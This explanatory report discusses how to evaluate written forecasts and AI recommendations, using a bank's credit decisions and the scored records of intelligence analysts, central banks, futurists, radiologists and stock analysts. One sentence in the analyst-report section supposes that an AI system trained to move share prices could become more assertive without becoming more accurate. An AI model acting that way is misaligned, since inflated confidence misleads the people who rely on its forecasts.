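Companies also act on the risks they face. An increase of one standard deviation in the political risk score was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point rise in the chance that a company would lobby the government in the next quarter. If the lobbying blocks a new rule, a backtest that looks for the rule will count a sound warning as wrong.

### The outcome of the action not taken

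If an AI recommends that "the bank should cut its credit line", the bank can see only the outcome of the choice it makes. Statisticians call the outcome of the other choice a counterfactual outcome. If the bank cuts the line and Northfield survives, the cut may have been unnecessary, or it may have forced Northfield to save cash in time.

The problem is more extreme for new loans. A lender observes repayment or default only if it makes the loan, as Wei (2020) explains in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*. This is called the selective labels problem because a human decision determines which cases have an outcome to learn from. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, hiring and child welfare.

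Cases with known outcomes are rarely typical. Suppose the AI system recommends cutting 100 credit lines. Officers cut 80 and keep 20, mostly for borrowers they know well. Two of those 20 default, but this 10% rate can't be assumed for all 100. Without further assumptions, the default rate if all 100 lines had been left intact could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the other 80 borrowers would have defaulted, to 82%, if all of them would have. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same point about training, that a model that learns only from cases a person selected can predict outcomes only for people like those selected.

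One response is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients, because treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors can observe. It scores cases with certain outcomes in the ordinary way and uses experts' guesses for the rest. A bank could ask a panel of credit officers what Northfield would have done if its credit line had been left unchanged, but it should report those results separately, as agreement with the officers' judgment.

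### Randomised use

Randomising is the cleanest way to estimate the missing outcomes. The bank could cut a random half of the lines the system recommends cutting and keep the other half. The difference in average losses between the two groups estimates the effect of the cuts. This requires that officers follow the assignment and that cutting one borrower's line does not affect another borrower, as it might if Northfield's supplier were also in the trial.

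Such a trial also needs many borrowers. Suppose 200 borrowers with cut lines cost the bank an average of $30,000 each, including lost fees, and 200 with intact lines cost $42,000. If these costs have a standard deviation of $150,000, the 95% interval for the saving per borrower runs from about -$17,000 to $41,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of $12,000, the bank would need about 2,450 borrowers in each group.

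Many banks would refuse to cut credit by lottery, and borrowers would have reason to complain. A milder design shows officers the system's recommendation for a random half of the files and leaves every decision to them. This measures what the recommendations contribute in practice, including the effect of officers ignoring them. Officers may apply what they learn from the recommendations to their other files, so it can be better to randomise by officer or by branch.

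### Comparing lenient and strict officers

A bank that won't randomise may be able to test an AI system by using differences in how readily its officers approve loans. Suppose it assigns files in rotation, so that each officer gets a similar mix. One officer approves 90 of 100 loan applications and another approves 60. The AI system ranks the lenient officer's 90 loans by risk, and the bank removes the 30 riskiest from the calculation. If three of the remaining 60 borrowers defaulted, compared with five of the strict officer's 60, the system appears to choose better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

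The bank knows the outcome of all 90 loans. But the comparison assumes that the system would also have rejected the ten applications that the lenient officer rejected, and that the two officers manage their loans equally well after approving them.

For existing credit lines, the same idea can estimate the effect of a cut. If one officer cuts 10 of 100 lines and has total losses of $3.0 million, and another cuts 40 of 100 and has losses of $2.4 million, the 30 extra cuts saved $600,000, or an average of $20,000 each. The estimate assumes that the officers affect losses only through the cuts, and that the strict officer would cut every line the lenient one would. It applies only to borrowers whose lines one officer would cut and the other would not.

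Neither calculation helps with cases that every officer would treat alike. If all of them would cut Northfield's line, the bank has no similar borrower with an intact line for comparison. According to the 2018 paper on expert consistency, this is likely when decisions depend on experts' predictions of the outcome itself, because some cases then have almost no chance of getting a label.

### Off-policy estimates

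An off-policy estimate uses records of past decisions to work out how a different decision rule would have performed. The bank keeps the cases in which officers happened to do what the AI system would have recommended, and gives more weight to those that were less likely. If $a_i$ is the action taken for borrower $i$, $\pi(x_i)$ is the system's recommendation given the file $x_i$, and $r_i$ is the loss, the estimated average loss is

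$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1[a_i=\pi(x_i)]}{P(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

Suppose the bank has 100 strong borrowers and 100 weak ones. Officers cut 10% of the strong borrowers' lines and 50% of the weak borrowers' lines. The system would keep every strong borrower's line and cut every weak borrower's. The 90 strong borrowers with intact lines cost the bank $5,000 each on average, and the 50 weak borrowers with cut lines cost $40,000 each. A simple average over these 140 cases gives $17,500, which is too low because strong borrowers are overrepresented. Weighting each strong borrower by 1/0.9 and each weak one by 1/0.5 gives the correct $22,500.

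The method is cheap because it needs no new decisions, but its main assumption is hard to defend in a bank. It assumes that the file contains everything that influenced both the officer's choice and the loss. If an officer cut Northfield's credit line after its finance director was evasive on the phone, and nobody noted the call in the file, Northfield is not comparable to borrowers with the same accounts whose lines were not cut.

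Every action must also have had a reasonable chance of happening. If officers cut only 1% of the lines in some group, each of those few cases counts 100 times, and one unlucky default can dominate the result. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses assumptions of this kind to obtain a single estimate. When decision-makers see information that the data lack, the paper gives a range instead. For a bank whose officers rely on phone calls and meetings, a wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate.

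### A good decision and a good result

Even a bank that knew both outcomes for Northfield could misjudge the advice, because a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose Northfield has a 30% chance of default, which would cost the bank $2 million if it keeps the line and $1 million if it cuts it. Cutting the line also costs $100,000 in lost fees. The expected cost is $600,000 if the bank keeps the line and $400,000 if it cuts it, so cutting is the better decision. But Northfield has a 70% chance of surviving, in which case the bank will have given up $100,000 without avoiding any loss.

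These costs also let the bank partly check the recommendation. A cut costs $100,000 whether or not Northfield defaults and saves $1 million if it does, so it pays only if the chance of default is above 10%. Recommending the cut therefore implies a default probability above 10%. If only 4% of comparable borrowers default when the bank keeps their lines, the recommendations to cut are wrong on average.

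The calculation so far assumes that cutting the line doesn't affect the chance of default. If the cut would raise Northfield's chance of default from 30% to 55%, the expected cost of cutting becomes $650,000 and the bank should keep the line. The system should therefore state the probability of default under each action and the costs it assumed. An officer can then check immediately whether the recommendation follows from those figures, but the bank needs outcomes from many borrowers to learn whether the probabilities were right.

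## The scored record of intelligence analysts, central banks and commentators

People wrote forecasts in prose long before LLMs did, and researchers have compared some of those forecasts with what happened. A bank can use this research to estimate roughly how much of an ordinary report it can score and how accurate good human writers are.

### Canadian intelligence forecasts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The finished reports gave likelihoods only in words, but the analysts put numbers beside their forecasts in the internal versions. For example, one wrote that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months.

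Fewer than half of the judgments in these reports reached the final analysis:

| Stage | Judgments left | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 | 100% |
| Forecasts with no condition attached | 2,315 | 60% |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 | 50% |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 | 40% |
| Forecasts in the main analysis | 1,514 | 39% |

A quarter of the judgments explained past or current events, and 15% were conditional forecasts. About one in six of the unconditional forecasts had no numerical probability because the analyst had used a word such as "could" or "might". Two outside experts looked up what had happened, but a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities were too imprecise for a clear answer. The experts agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded.

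The 1,514 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the base rate. Most of the improvement came from discrimination, since 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The missing cases don't seem to explain the result. The score rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included the unclear outcomes with partial credit, and to 0.097 when they counted forecasts without numbers as 50%.

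The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Changing most of their probabilities to more extreme ones on the same scale, such as 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, would have reduced the typical calibration gap from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, the researchers fitted and tested this correction on the same forecasts. It also changed 90% to 100%, which few banks would want to do with a credit forecast. Officials who had already learned to read these analysts' "likely" as "very likely" would need to know about the change, or they would adjust forecasts that had already been corrected.

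Underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend each assessment to managers and sceptical officials. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* points out that agencies train analysts to avoid overconfidence but virtually ignore underconfidence, so the training could make it worse.

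The benchmark of 0.240 is lenient, though. Wars between countries rarely start in any given six months, so someone with no access to intelligence could have forecast "no war" and scored well. The study had no comparison group answering the same questions.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts and translated the analysts' words into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. They did as well on the key judgments at the front of reports as on the rest, which is some evidence that they didn't succeed mainly by predicting easy or trivial things.

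But the researchers could assign a probability to only 2,013 of the forecasts, or 56%. In the earlier study, where the analysts chose the numbers themselves, 84% of the unconditional forecasts had a probability. The two sets of reports may differ in other ways, but an author who has to pick a number while writing can less easily leave the likelihood vague.

These scores also depend on what the analysts meant by their words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of the Canadian work and found that accuracy fell substantially when readers relied on their own interpretations of those words. They recommend putting numbers in the finished reports.

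### American reports and their readers

American intelligence reports did less well when readers had to infer the probabilities. In Stastny and Lehner's comparison, a prediction market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth than those readers inferred from the reports. The reports also failed a simple value-added test, because reading one didn't make readers' own forecasts more accurate on average.

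A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, questions whether the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports measured the reports at all, because they were strongly correlated with the readers' own opinions. The readers' individual forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and marginally more accurate than the market's once they had read the reports.

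A bank that asks credit officers what probability a note implies should therefore also record what they thought before reading it. If officers who were already worried about Northfield infer 80% from the note and the others infer 50%, the inferred probability partly reflects the officers' earlier views.

### Turning central-bank prose into an index

Central banks publish numerical forecasts with written commentary. The numbers are easy to check, so researchers have asked whether the commentary contains information that the numbers don't.

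A common method is to count words from fixed lists. If a 400-word passage has 14 optimistic words such as "strong" and six pessimistic ones such as "weak", its tone is (14 − 6)/400, or 2%. The next step is to see whether tone predicts the errors in the published numbers:

$$y_{t+h}-\hat y_{t+h}=\alpha+\beta\,T_t+\varepsilon_{t+h}.$$

Here $\hat y_{t+h}$ is the forecast made at time $t$ for $h$ quarters ahead, $y_{t+h}$ is what happened, $T_t$ is the tone of the text and $\varepsilon_{t+h}$ is the remaining error. If $\beta$ is zero, the tone adds no information to the numerical forecast. If $\beta$ is positive in a forecast of growth, growth tends to be higher than forecast when the text is cheerful and lower when it is gloomy.

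*The power of narrative sentiment in economic forecasts* (Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah, 2023) applied this approach to the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff wrote before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates. The tone of the text predicted errors in the staff's forecasts of growth and unemployment up to four quarters ahead. It also predicted errors in private forecasts. An earlier version, *The Power of Narratives in Economic Forecasts* (2020), found that tone was most informative when uncertainty was high and the staff expected weak growth.

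One possible explanation is that the number gives the most likely outcome while the text describes the risks. Suppose the staff think growth of 2% is most likely but see a one-in-five chance of a recession in which output falls by 2%. The probability-weighted average is growth of 1.2%. If they publish 2% and write about the danger of recession, growth will on average fall short of the forecast when the text is gloomy, even though the staff made no mistake.

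*Forecasting and forecast narratives* (Clements and Reade, 2020) found a similar but narrower effect in the Bank of England's quarterly Inflation Reports from 1997 to 2018. Sentiment in the text predicted errors in the growth forecasts but not in the inflation forecasts. The paper found no evidence that a change in sentiment predicted later changes in either forecast. The sample has at most 88 reports and includes the financial crisis, so a few very bad quarters may account for much of the result.

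The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tests the Bank's own numerical forecasts for accuracy, bias and efficiency. A forecast is efficient if nobody could have predicted its errors from information available at the time. Clements and Reade's result suggests that the Bank's growth forecasts were inefficient, because their errors could have been predicted from the Bank's own commentary.

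Other researchers have treated prose as the forecast. Stekler and Symington (2016), in *Evaluating qualitative forecasts*, turned the Federal Reserve committee's minutes from 2006 to 2010 into indexes of optimism and pessimism about the economy. The committee examined a lot of data, including indicators that usually give early warning of a downturn, but it did not predict the Great Recession or recognise it quickly.

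Ericsson (2015), in *Eliciting GDP Forecasts from the FOMC's Minutes Around the Financial Crisis*, reinterpreted the same indexes as growth forecasts and found relatively little bias. The two findings are compatible because a forecaster can be nearly right on average over five years and still miss the most important turning point. Ericsson also used the indexes to estimate the staff's Greenbook growth forecasts years before the Federal Reserve released them. This was possible because the minutes contain information about those forecasts, according to a Federal Reserve note (2016).

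A bank could use the regression to test whether its AI system's prose contains information missing from the system's stated probabilities. It would regress the outcome of each claim (1 or 0) minus the stated probability on the tone of the note. Suppose borrowers given a 20% chance of a breach do breach 30% of the time when the note is gloomy and 10% when it is cheerful. An officer who reads only the probability would then miss useful information. But a tone index can't show which sentence in the note was right, and a word count may treat "no sign of weakness" as pessimistic.

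### Political experts and futurists

In the best-known study of commentators, which began in the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts on politics and economics to give probabilities for specified outcomes, such as whether a country's government spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. He made almost no use of their prose. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, the experts had made more than 80,000 forecasts.

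Tetlock's experts were more accurate than undergraduates but less accurate than simple statistical models, and they were overconfident. Experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") did better than those who explained everything with one theory ("hedgehogs"). Mandel and Barnes calculated that even the best of Tetlock's forecasters explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts. The comparison is unfair, because Tetlock set the questions for his experts while the analysts chose what to write about.

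When experts' predictions failed, many told Tetlock that they had been nearly right or that the event was only delayed. Tetlock could still score the forecasts because the experts had given probabilities. People who grade predictions in old books don't have recorded probabilities, so they have to decide how much allowance to make for near misses and delays.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions about 2009. Kurzweil later graded 147 of them and counted 127, or 86%, as correct. These included 12 that had not quite come true by the end of 2009, which he called "essentially correct" because they were expected within a few years. In 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions, and they judged fewer than half to be true or mostly true. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu graded a different selection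 of predictions and put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%.

Graders have also disagreed about the predictions of science-fiction writers. In 2022 the research firm Arb collected predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst, and Karnofsky concluded that the futurists' record looked "fine". Luu thought the grading was far too generous. The three writers had given no probabilities or resolution rules that either side could appeal to.

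### The grading of "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing how AI might develop over the following years. They tried to make it easier to check by being "as concrete and quantitative as possible". The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, has graded it several times.

For each quantitative prediction, the graders estimate how fast events moved relative to the scenario. For example, in the scenario, OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. The actual valuation reached that figure in October, after six months, so on this measure events moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

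The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The graders preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less central. That is a reasonable argument, though the choice makes a large difference.

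An error in the original scenario made one grade especially uncertain. The graders compared the length of coding tasks that AI systems could complete with 80% reliability against a forecast. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in a published graph, which contained the error, but at 104% of the pace in a central trajectory from the model behind the forecast.

The qualitative grades left even more room for judgment. The scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat tools such as Slack. The graders did not see an especially large amount of this but thought "the spirit of the prediction" was correct. They marked a description of how developers train models as still true, but admitted that it was already true when they wrote it. The scenario also predicted that extreme incidents would stop. The graders left open whether xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself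 "MechaHitler" contradicted this, because users had partly prompted it.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90% of the predicted pace, according to the organisation's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the change may come from the choice of predictions, because the graders dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including one that had gone badly. They also wondered whether they should have measured public interest in AI differently, since their chosen survey showed no increase. Still, they called the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because China had not merged its AI projects as predicted.

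In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used an estimate from the AI evaluation group METR to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the forecasters' models had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

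Outsiders have graded the scenario too. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called its mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and put reality about a month behind. For predictions only four or five months ahead, a month is a delay of at least a fifth. The *AI 2027 Tracker* followed 53 predictions for about a year:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
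| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's author counts the first three groups as successes, which gives 27 of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the predictions marked "emerging" or "not yet testable" raises the figure to 87%, while counting only confirmed predictions lowers it to 26%.

These percentages are not Brier scores, because the scenario did not assign a probability to each event. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, the scenario is too fast, but those median dates may have been about right. A bank would face the same problem if its AI system wrote a detailed story of Northfield's decline and added that it was only one of many possibilities.

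The annual State of AI Report (2026) makes about ten predictions a year and grades them publicly the next year. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report is more open about its record than most commentators are, but its hit rate is hard to judge without probabilities for the predictions or another forecaster's results for comparison. A rate of 48% could be excellent if the predictions were of unlikely events, or poor if they were of likely ones.

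Graders also disagree about which predictions failed. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leo do* called this the essay's clearest miss because the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader replied that it wasn't yet April and that an error of less than a factor of two was not so bad, and the grader softened the wording. A later scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), instead said the clearest miss was the prediction that open-source models would fade.

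Comparing forecasters is often more informative than grading one alone. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Compared with these forecasts, a scenario that predicted somewhat too fast progress may still have been one of the better guides.

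### Mammogram reports

Radiologists also write free text, but in breast imaging they have to add a category that anyone can check later. The American College of Radiology developed the system, called BI-RADS, in the early 1990s. Apart from categories for incomplete examinations and known cancers, it works like this:

| Category | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2: negative or benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
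| 3: probably benign | Up to 2% | Another scan within months |
| 4A: low suspicion | 2–10% | Biopsy |
| 4B: moderate suspicion | 10–50% | Biopsy |
| 4C: high suspicion | 50–95% | Biopsy |
| 5: highly suggestive of cancer | At least 95% | Biopsy |

Unlike words such as "possibly" in other scan reports, a BI-RADS category already has a defined range of cancer probabilities, so scoring it doesn't require a survey. If a radiologist puts 200 women in category 4B and biopsies find cancer in only ten, the 5% rate is below the category's range and the radiologist is using the category too readily.

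US federal rules require every mammogram report to include an overall assessment, and every clinic to follow up positive mammograms and compare them with biopsy results. Because all the reports use the same categories, researchers can pool the records. In 2017 Constance Lehman and colleagues published results for about 1.7 million screening mammograms. Radiologists detected 87% of the cancers that appeared within a year and correctly cleared 89% of the women without cancer. Only 59% of the radiologists were within the recommended range for how often they called a mammogram abnormal, a problem that an individual radiologist could easily miss.

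Women with a negative mammogram rarely have a biopsy, so the audit can find missed cancers only with data from cancer registries. It also checks only the category, so it would not detect a report whose alarming prose contradicted a reassuring category.

The Canadian analysts' internal numbers worked in much the same way. Each analyst chose a value from a fixed scale while writing, so nobody had to guess it later. But the analysts also chose which events to forecast, and two experts had to research the outcomes afterwards. Radiologists, by contrast, answer the same question about every patient, and a biopsy done as part of the patient's care settles a suspicious case. The futurists supplied neither a scale nor an agreed way to establish outcomes, which is why their graders could reach such different results.

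A bank could attach a similar category to every credit note, with a fixed range for the chance of a covenant breach and a usual next step. The next step needs more care than in radiology because a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer without changing the result, while cutting Northfield's credit line could cause the predicted breach. For the middle categories, the bank would learn more from a step that mainly gathers information, such as asking the borrower for monthly accounts.

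## Financial analysts' reports compared with later results

A stockbroker's report on a company typically combines several pages of argument with a rating such as "buy" or "hold", a forecast of earnings per share, and a target price, usually for twelve months ahead. Each report has a date, companies announce their earnings every quarter, and share prices are public. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of thousands of reports with later results without writing a resolution rule for each one.

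However, analysts include some fields less often than others. Asquith, Mikhail and Au (2003), in *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports*, hand-coded 1,126 reports that leading American analysts wrote between 1997 and 1999. Almost all the reports had an earnings forecast, but only 73% had a target price. Analysts gave a target in 94% of the reports that repeated a "strong buy" rating and in 11% of those that repeated a "hold". Only six reports rated the shares "sell" or "strong sell". A record of target prices therefore mostly covers shares that the analysts liked.

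### Target prices

Asquith and colleagues counted a price target as accurate if the share price reached it at any time in the next twelve months, and 54.3% of 818 targets were accurate by that rule. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013), in *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, found that share prices reached 64% of targets from 2000 to 2009 at some time during the twelve months, but met only 38% at the end of that period.

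The gap between 64% and 38% comes entirely from the rule for deciding whether a target was met. If a share starts at $100 with a target of $120, reaches $121 in April and ends the year at $80, it meets the target under a rule that counts any price during the year but misses it under a rule that counts only the year-end price.

Neither figure is evidence of skill without a benchmark. Suppose a share's price moves at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, and has an annual volatility of 40%. Once the price reaches the target, it is equally likely to finish the year above or below it. The chance of reaching the target at some time is therefore about twice the chance of finishing above it:

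| Target above today's price | Chance of finishing the year above it | Chance of reaching it at some time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 90% |
| 20% | 32% | 65% |
| 70% | 9% | 18% |

Someone who knew nothing about these companies could set every target 20% above the current price and come close to the analysts' record. The match is partly luck, because real shares differ in volatility and analysts choose different targets, but a 64% success rate could come from choosing modest targets. The random benchmark also explains much of why Asquith and colleagues found that share prices reached 74.4% of targets up to 10% away, but less than a quarter of those at least 70% away.

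The overall market also affects the results. American share prices rose strongly from 1997 to 1999, so many shares would have reached their targets whatever the analyst knew about the company. Asquith and colleagues left readers to judge whether 54% was a good record in a rising market. In the decade that Bradshaw and colleagues studied, the returns implied by the targets exceeded actual returns by an average of 15 percentage points, and the average absolute error was 45%.

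A fairer test would compare each share with the market or with similar companies. It would also keep companies that went bankrupt or left the exchange during the year, because dropping them could remove some of the worst misses.

Past accuracy is little help in choosing an analyst. Bradshaw and colleagues found that some analysts were persistently better at setting price targets, but the differences were small. Investors didn't react more strongly to new targets from analysts whose recent ones had been accurate. Asquith and colleagues found that the valuation method an analyst used made no clear difference to accuracy.

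### What the prose adds

Researchers usually test the text of an analyst's report by checking whether the share price moves when the report comes out, after allowing for changes in the report's numbers. Asquith and colleagues scored the strength of the arguments in each report and found that stronger arguments went with larger price moves. Their full model explained about 26% of the variation in those moves, compared with 5% to 8% in earlier studies that used only the numbers. About half the reports came out at the same time as other company news, but the results were similar for the rest.

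Huang, Zang and Zheng (2014), in *Evidence on the Information Content of Text in Analyst Reports*, measured the tone of 363,952 reports using software that had learned from labelled sentences which words tend to appear in favourable and unfavourable passages. The text gave investors information beyond the rating, earnings forecast and target price, and investors reacted more strongly to negative text than to positive text.

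A price reaction shows that investors believed the text, which could still be wrong. If an analyst wrongly warned that Northfield was losing its largest customer, Northfield's shares would probably fall that day too. Huang and colleagues also found that assertive and concise reports were more useful to investors, so an AI system trained to produce price reactions might become more assertive instead of more accurate.

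Later earnings are a better test. Huang and colleagues found that the text had some power to predict earnings growth over the next five years. *Analysts' qualitative statements and the profitability of favorable investment recommendations* (2017) found that analysts' written justifications helped to predict how profitable their favourable ratings would be, after allowing for the numbers in the reports.

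### Predicting returns from 1.2 million reports

*Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (Lv, 2025) is the largest test of the prose in analysts' reports, covering 1,194,330 reports from 2000 to 2023 on companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. An LLM, Llama 3 8B, converted each report into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content. A regression trained on earlier reports then used the embedding to predict the share's return over the next twelve months. The first five years were for training only, so the predictions start in 2005.

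Each month, Lv averaged the predictions from the past year's reports on each share and sorted the shares into ten groups by that average. A hypothetical portfolio bought the group with the highest predictions and sold short the group with the lowest, meaning it borrowed and sold those shares to profit if their prices fell. The portfolio gained an average of 1.04% a month.

Buying one group of shares and shorting another removes much of the effect of market-wide moves. Lv also adjusted for six factors known to go with higher returns, such as company size and recent price trends. The remaining gain was 0.68% a month, or 2.64 standard errors above zero. Gains were also significant after adjusting for three other sets of factors. But Lv tried four lengths for the averaging period and chose twelve months partly because it gave the highest statistical significance. The lowest of the four results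 was 1.99 standard errors above zero, which only just passes the usual test for significance.

These gains are before trading costs. If an investor replaced a fifth of the shares on each side every month and paid 0.25% on each purchase and sale, trading would cost 0.20% a month and leave a gain of 0.48%, which is less than 1.9 standard errors above zero. Borrowing shares to sell short would add to the cost, although most of the gain came from the shares the portfolio bought. Turnover may be lower than a fifth, because a year's average changes slowly. Even so, the published result doesn't show that an investor could have made money.

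A sample drawn from a stock index has to use the companies that were in the index at the date of each report, because a list of today's members would leave out many companies that failed. Even then, the results may not apply to small companies that few analysts follow.

Lv tested four models only on months after their training data ended, to check whether the LLMs could have learned later share prices in training. The portfolios still gained between 1.59% and 2.70% a month. The highest figure came from Llama 3, but it covers 15 months and is 1.4 standard errors above zero. The older model BERT provides better evidence, with a gain of 1.76% a month over 66 months, about 2.4 standard errors above zero. Neither figure is adjusted for the six factors.

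The predictions for single reports were much less impressive:

| Reports grouped by predicted return | Predicted 12-month return | Actual 12-month return | Two-day price move, compared with similar shares | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | −19% | 12% | +0.16% | +0.14 |
| Fifth tenth | 10% | 12% | +0.09% | 0.00 |
| Highest tenth | 43% | 17% | −0.09% | −0.09 |

Tone is the percentage of positive sentences minus the percentage of negative ones. The model predicted a gap of 62 percentage points between the top and bottom groups, but the actual gap was 5 points. Its predictions therefore separate stocks slightly but are very badly calibrated. The slight separation can be enough for an investor who holds many stocks and needs only the ranking, but not for a reader who takes a single prediction literally.

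### Predictive text and mistaken authors

The reports with the highest predicted returns were more pessimistic than average. They tended to coincide with downgrades and with a fall in the share price around their release. The spread in later returns was larger after disappointing earnings (7.5 percentage points) than after good ones (4.3 points).

Text can therefore predict returns even when its author is wrong, just as reversed warnings about borrowers are as informative as correct ones. If the shares analysts dislike tend to rise most, a model can learn to prefer those shares, but a client who followed the analysts' ratings would have done worse.

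Lv thinks that analysts, like investors, overreact to bad news, but that the longer discussion in their reports correctly describes a sound business. One report that accompanied a downgrade still called the shares "an attractive long-term investment". Passages on strategy and outlook made up 15% of the sentences but contributed 41% of the portfolio's return relative to its risk, and positive statements accounted for about half of that contribution. Sorting shares by tone alone produced no significant gain after adjusting for the six factors, so the portfolio's return did not come simply from buying shares with gloomy reports.

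This supports Lv's explanation but doesn't prove it. The calculation shows which passages helped the regression, but nobody checked whether the statements in them came true. Bad news might also mean that a company is riskier, so investors would demand a higher return for holding its shares. Factor models might not remove this effect, because they adjust only for the risks they measure.

A bank that wants to use old credit notes in a default model needs to test only whether they improve the model's predictions. If officers read the notes and act on them, the bank needs to test whether the claims they take from the notes come true. A note saying that "refinancing pressure is building" could improve the model's predictions but mislead officers if companies described this way usually recover.

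### Ten fixed questions

An embedding has 4,096 numbers with no obvious meaning. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, replaced them with ten scores that a person can inspect. The sample was 41,640 reports by one global broker on American companies from January 2017 to August 2026. An LLM answered the same ten questions about each report:

- Will earnings per share rise?
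- Will revenue rise?
- Will profitability improve?
- Is the share undervalued?
- Will the next earnings figure beat the market's forecast?
- Will dividends and share buybacks rise?
- Will the company's competitive position strengthen?
- Will conditions in its industry improve?
- Will government policy or regulation become more favourable?
- Will any specific future events move the share price (catalysts)?

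Each answer was a score from −3 (strongly unfavourable) to +3 (strongly favourable), with a short quotation or paraphrase as evidence. The LLM had to base the score on the analyst's view, not its own. Before scoring, software hid the company's name and everything about the target price.

The LLM left a topic's score blank if the report didn't discuss it, and gave a zero only if the analyst expressed a neutral view. About 65% of the reports had no score for dividends and buybacks, but only 3% had none for catalysts. Kim and Lim replaced the blanks with zeros in their prediction models, because other ways of handling them gave similar results. That is reasonable for prediction, but in a backtest of the analysts, someone who never mentioned dividends would appear to have forecast no change.

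The outcome in this test was the analyst's next change to the target price. Kim and Lim measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen raised target than to a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows this figure and the equivalent for cuts:

| Information in the model | Raised or unchanged | Cut or unchanged |
|---|---|---|
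| Latest change in the target, and the company's sector | 0.621 | 0.579 |
| The same, plus word counts from a financial dictionary | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| The same, plus the ten scores | 0.640 | 0.612 |
| The same, plus the better of two embeddings | 0.658 | 0.630 |

The ten scores add a little information, capturing about half to two-thirds of the improvement from the embedding. Analysts who expected earnings to beat the market's forecast tended to raise their targets later, perhaps because they waited for the results before changing them. Poor industry conditions and unfavourable catalysts were associated with later cuts. The score for growth in earnings per share had no clear link with later raises, probably because the current target already reflected that growth.

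The test shows that the prose contains hints about what analysts will do next, but not that the analysts are right. An analyst who grows steadily more pessimistic about a healthy company would be easy to predict but wrong. Market-wide moves could also explain some of the changes in target prices, because analysts often raise targets when share prices rise. The sample includes only reports followed by another target price, so it leaves out the last report before a broker stopped covering a company. Some of those companies may have failed or been taken over.

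The quoted evidence makes mistakes easier to find. In Kim and Lim's own example, a report on the chip company Nvidia, the LLM supported its score for the next earnings figure with a sentence about earnings that Nvidia had already announced. A bank could check a sample of the evidence for such errors.

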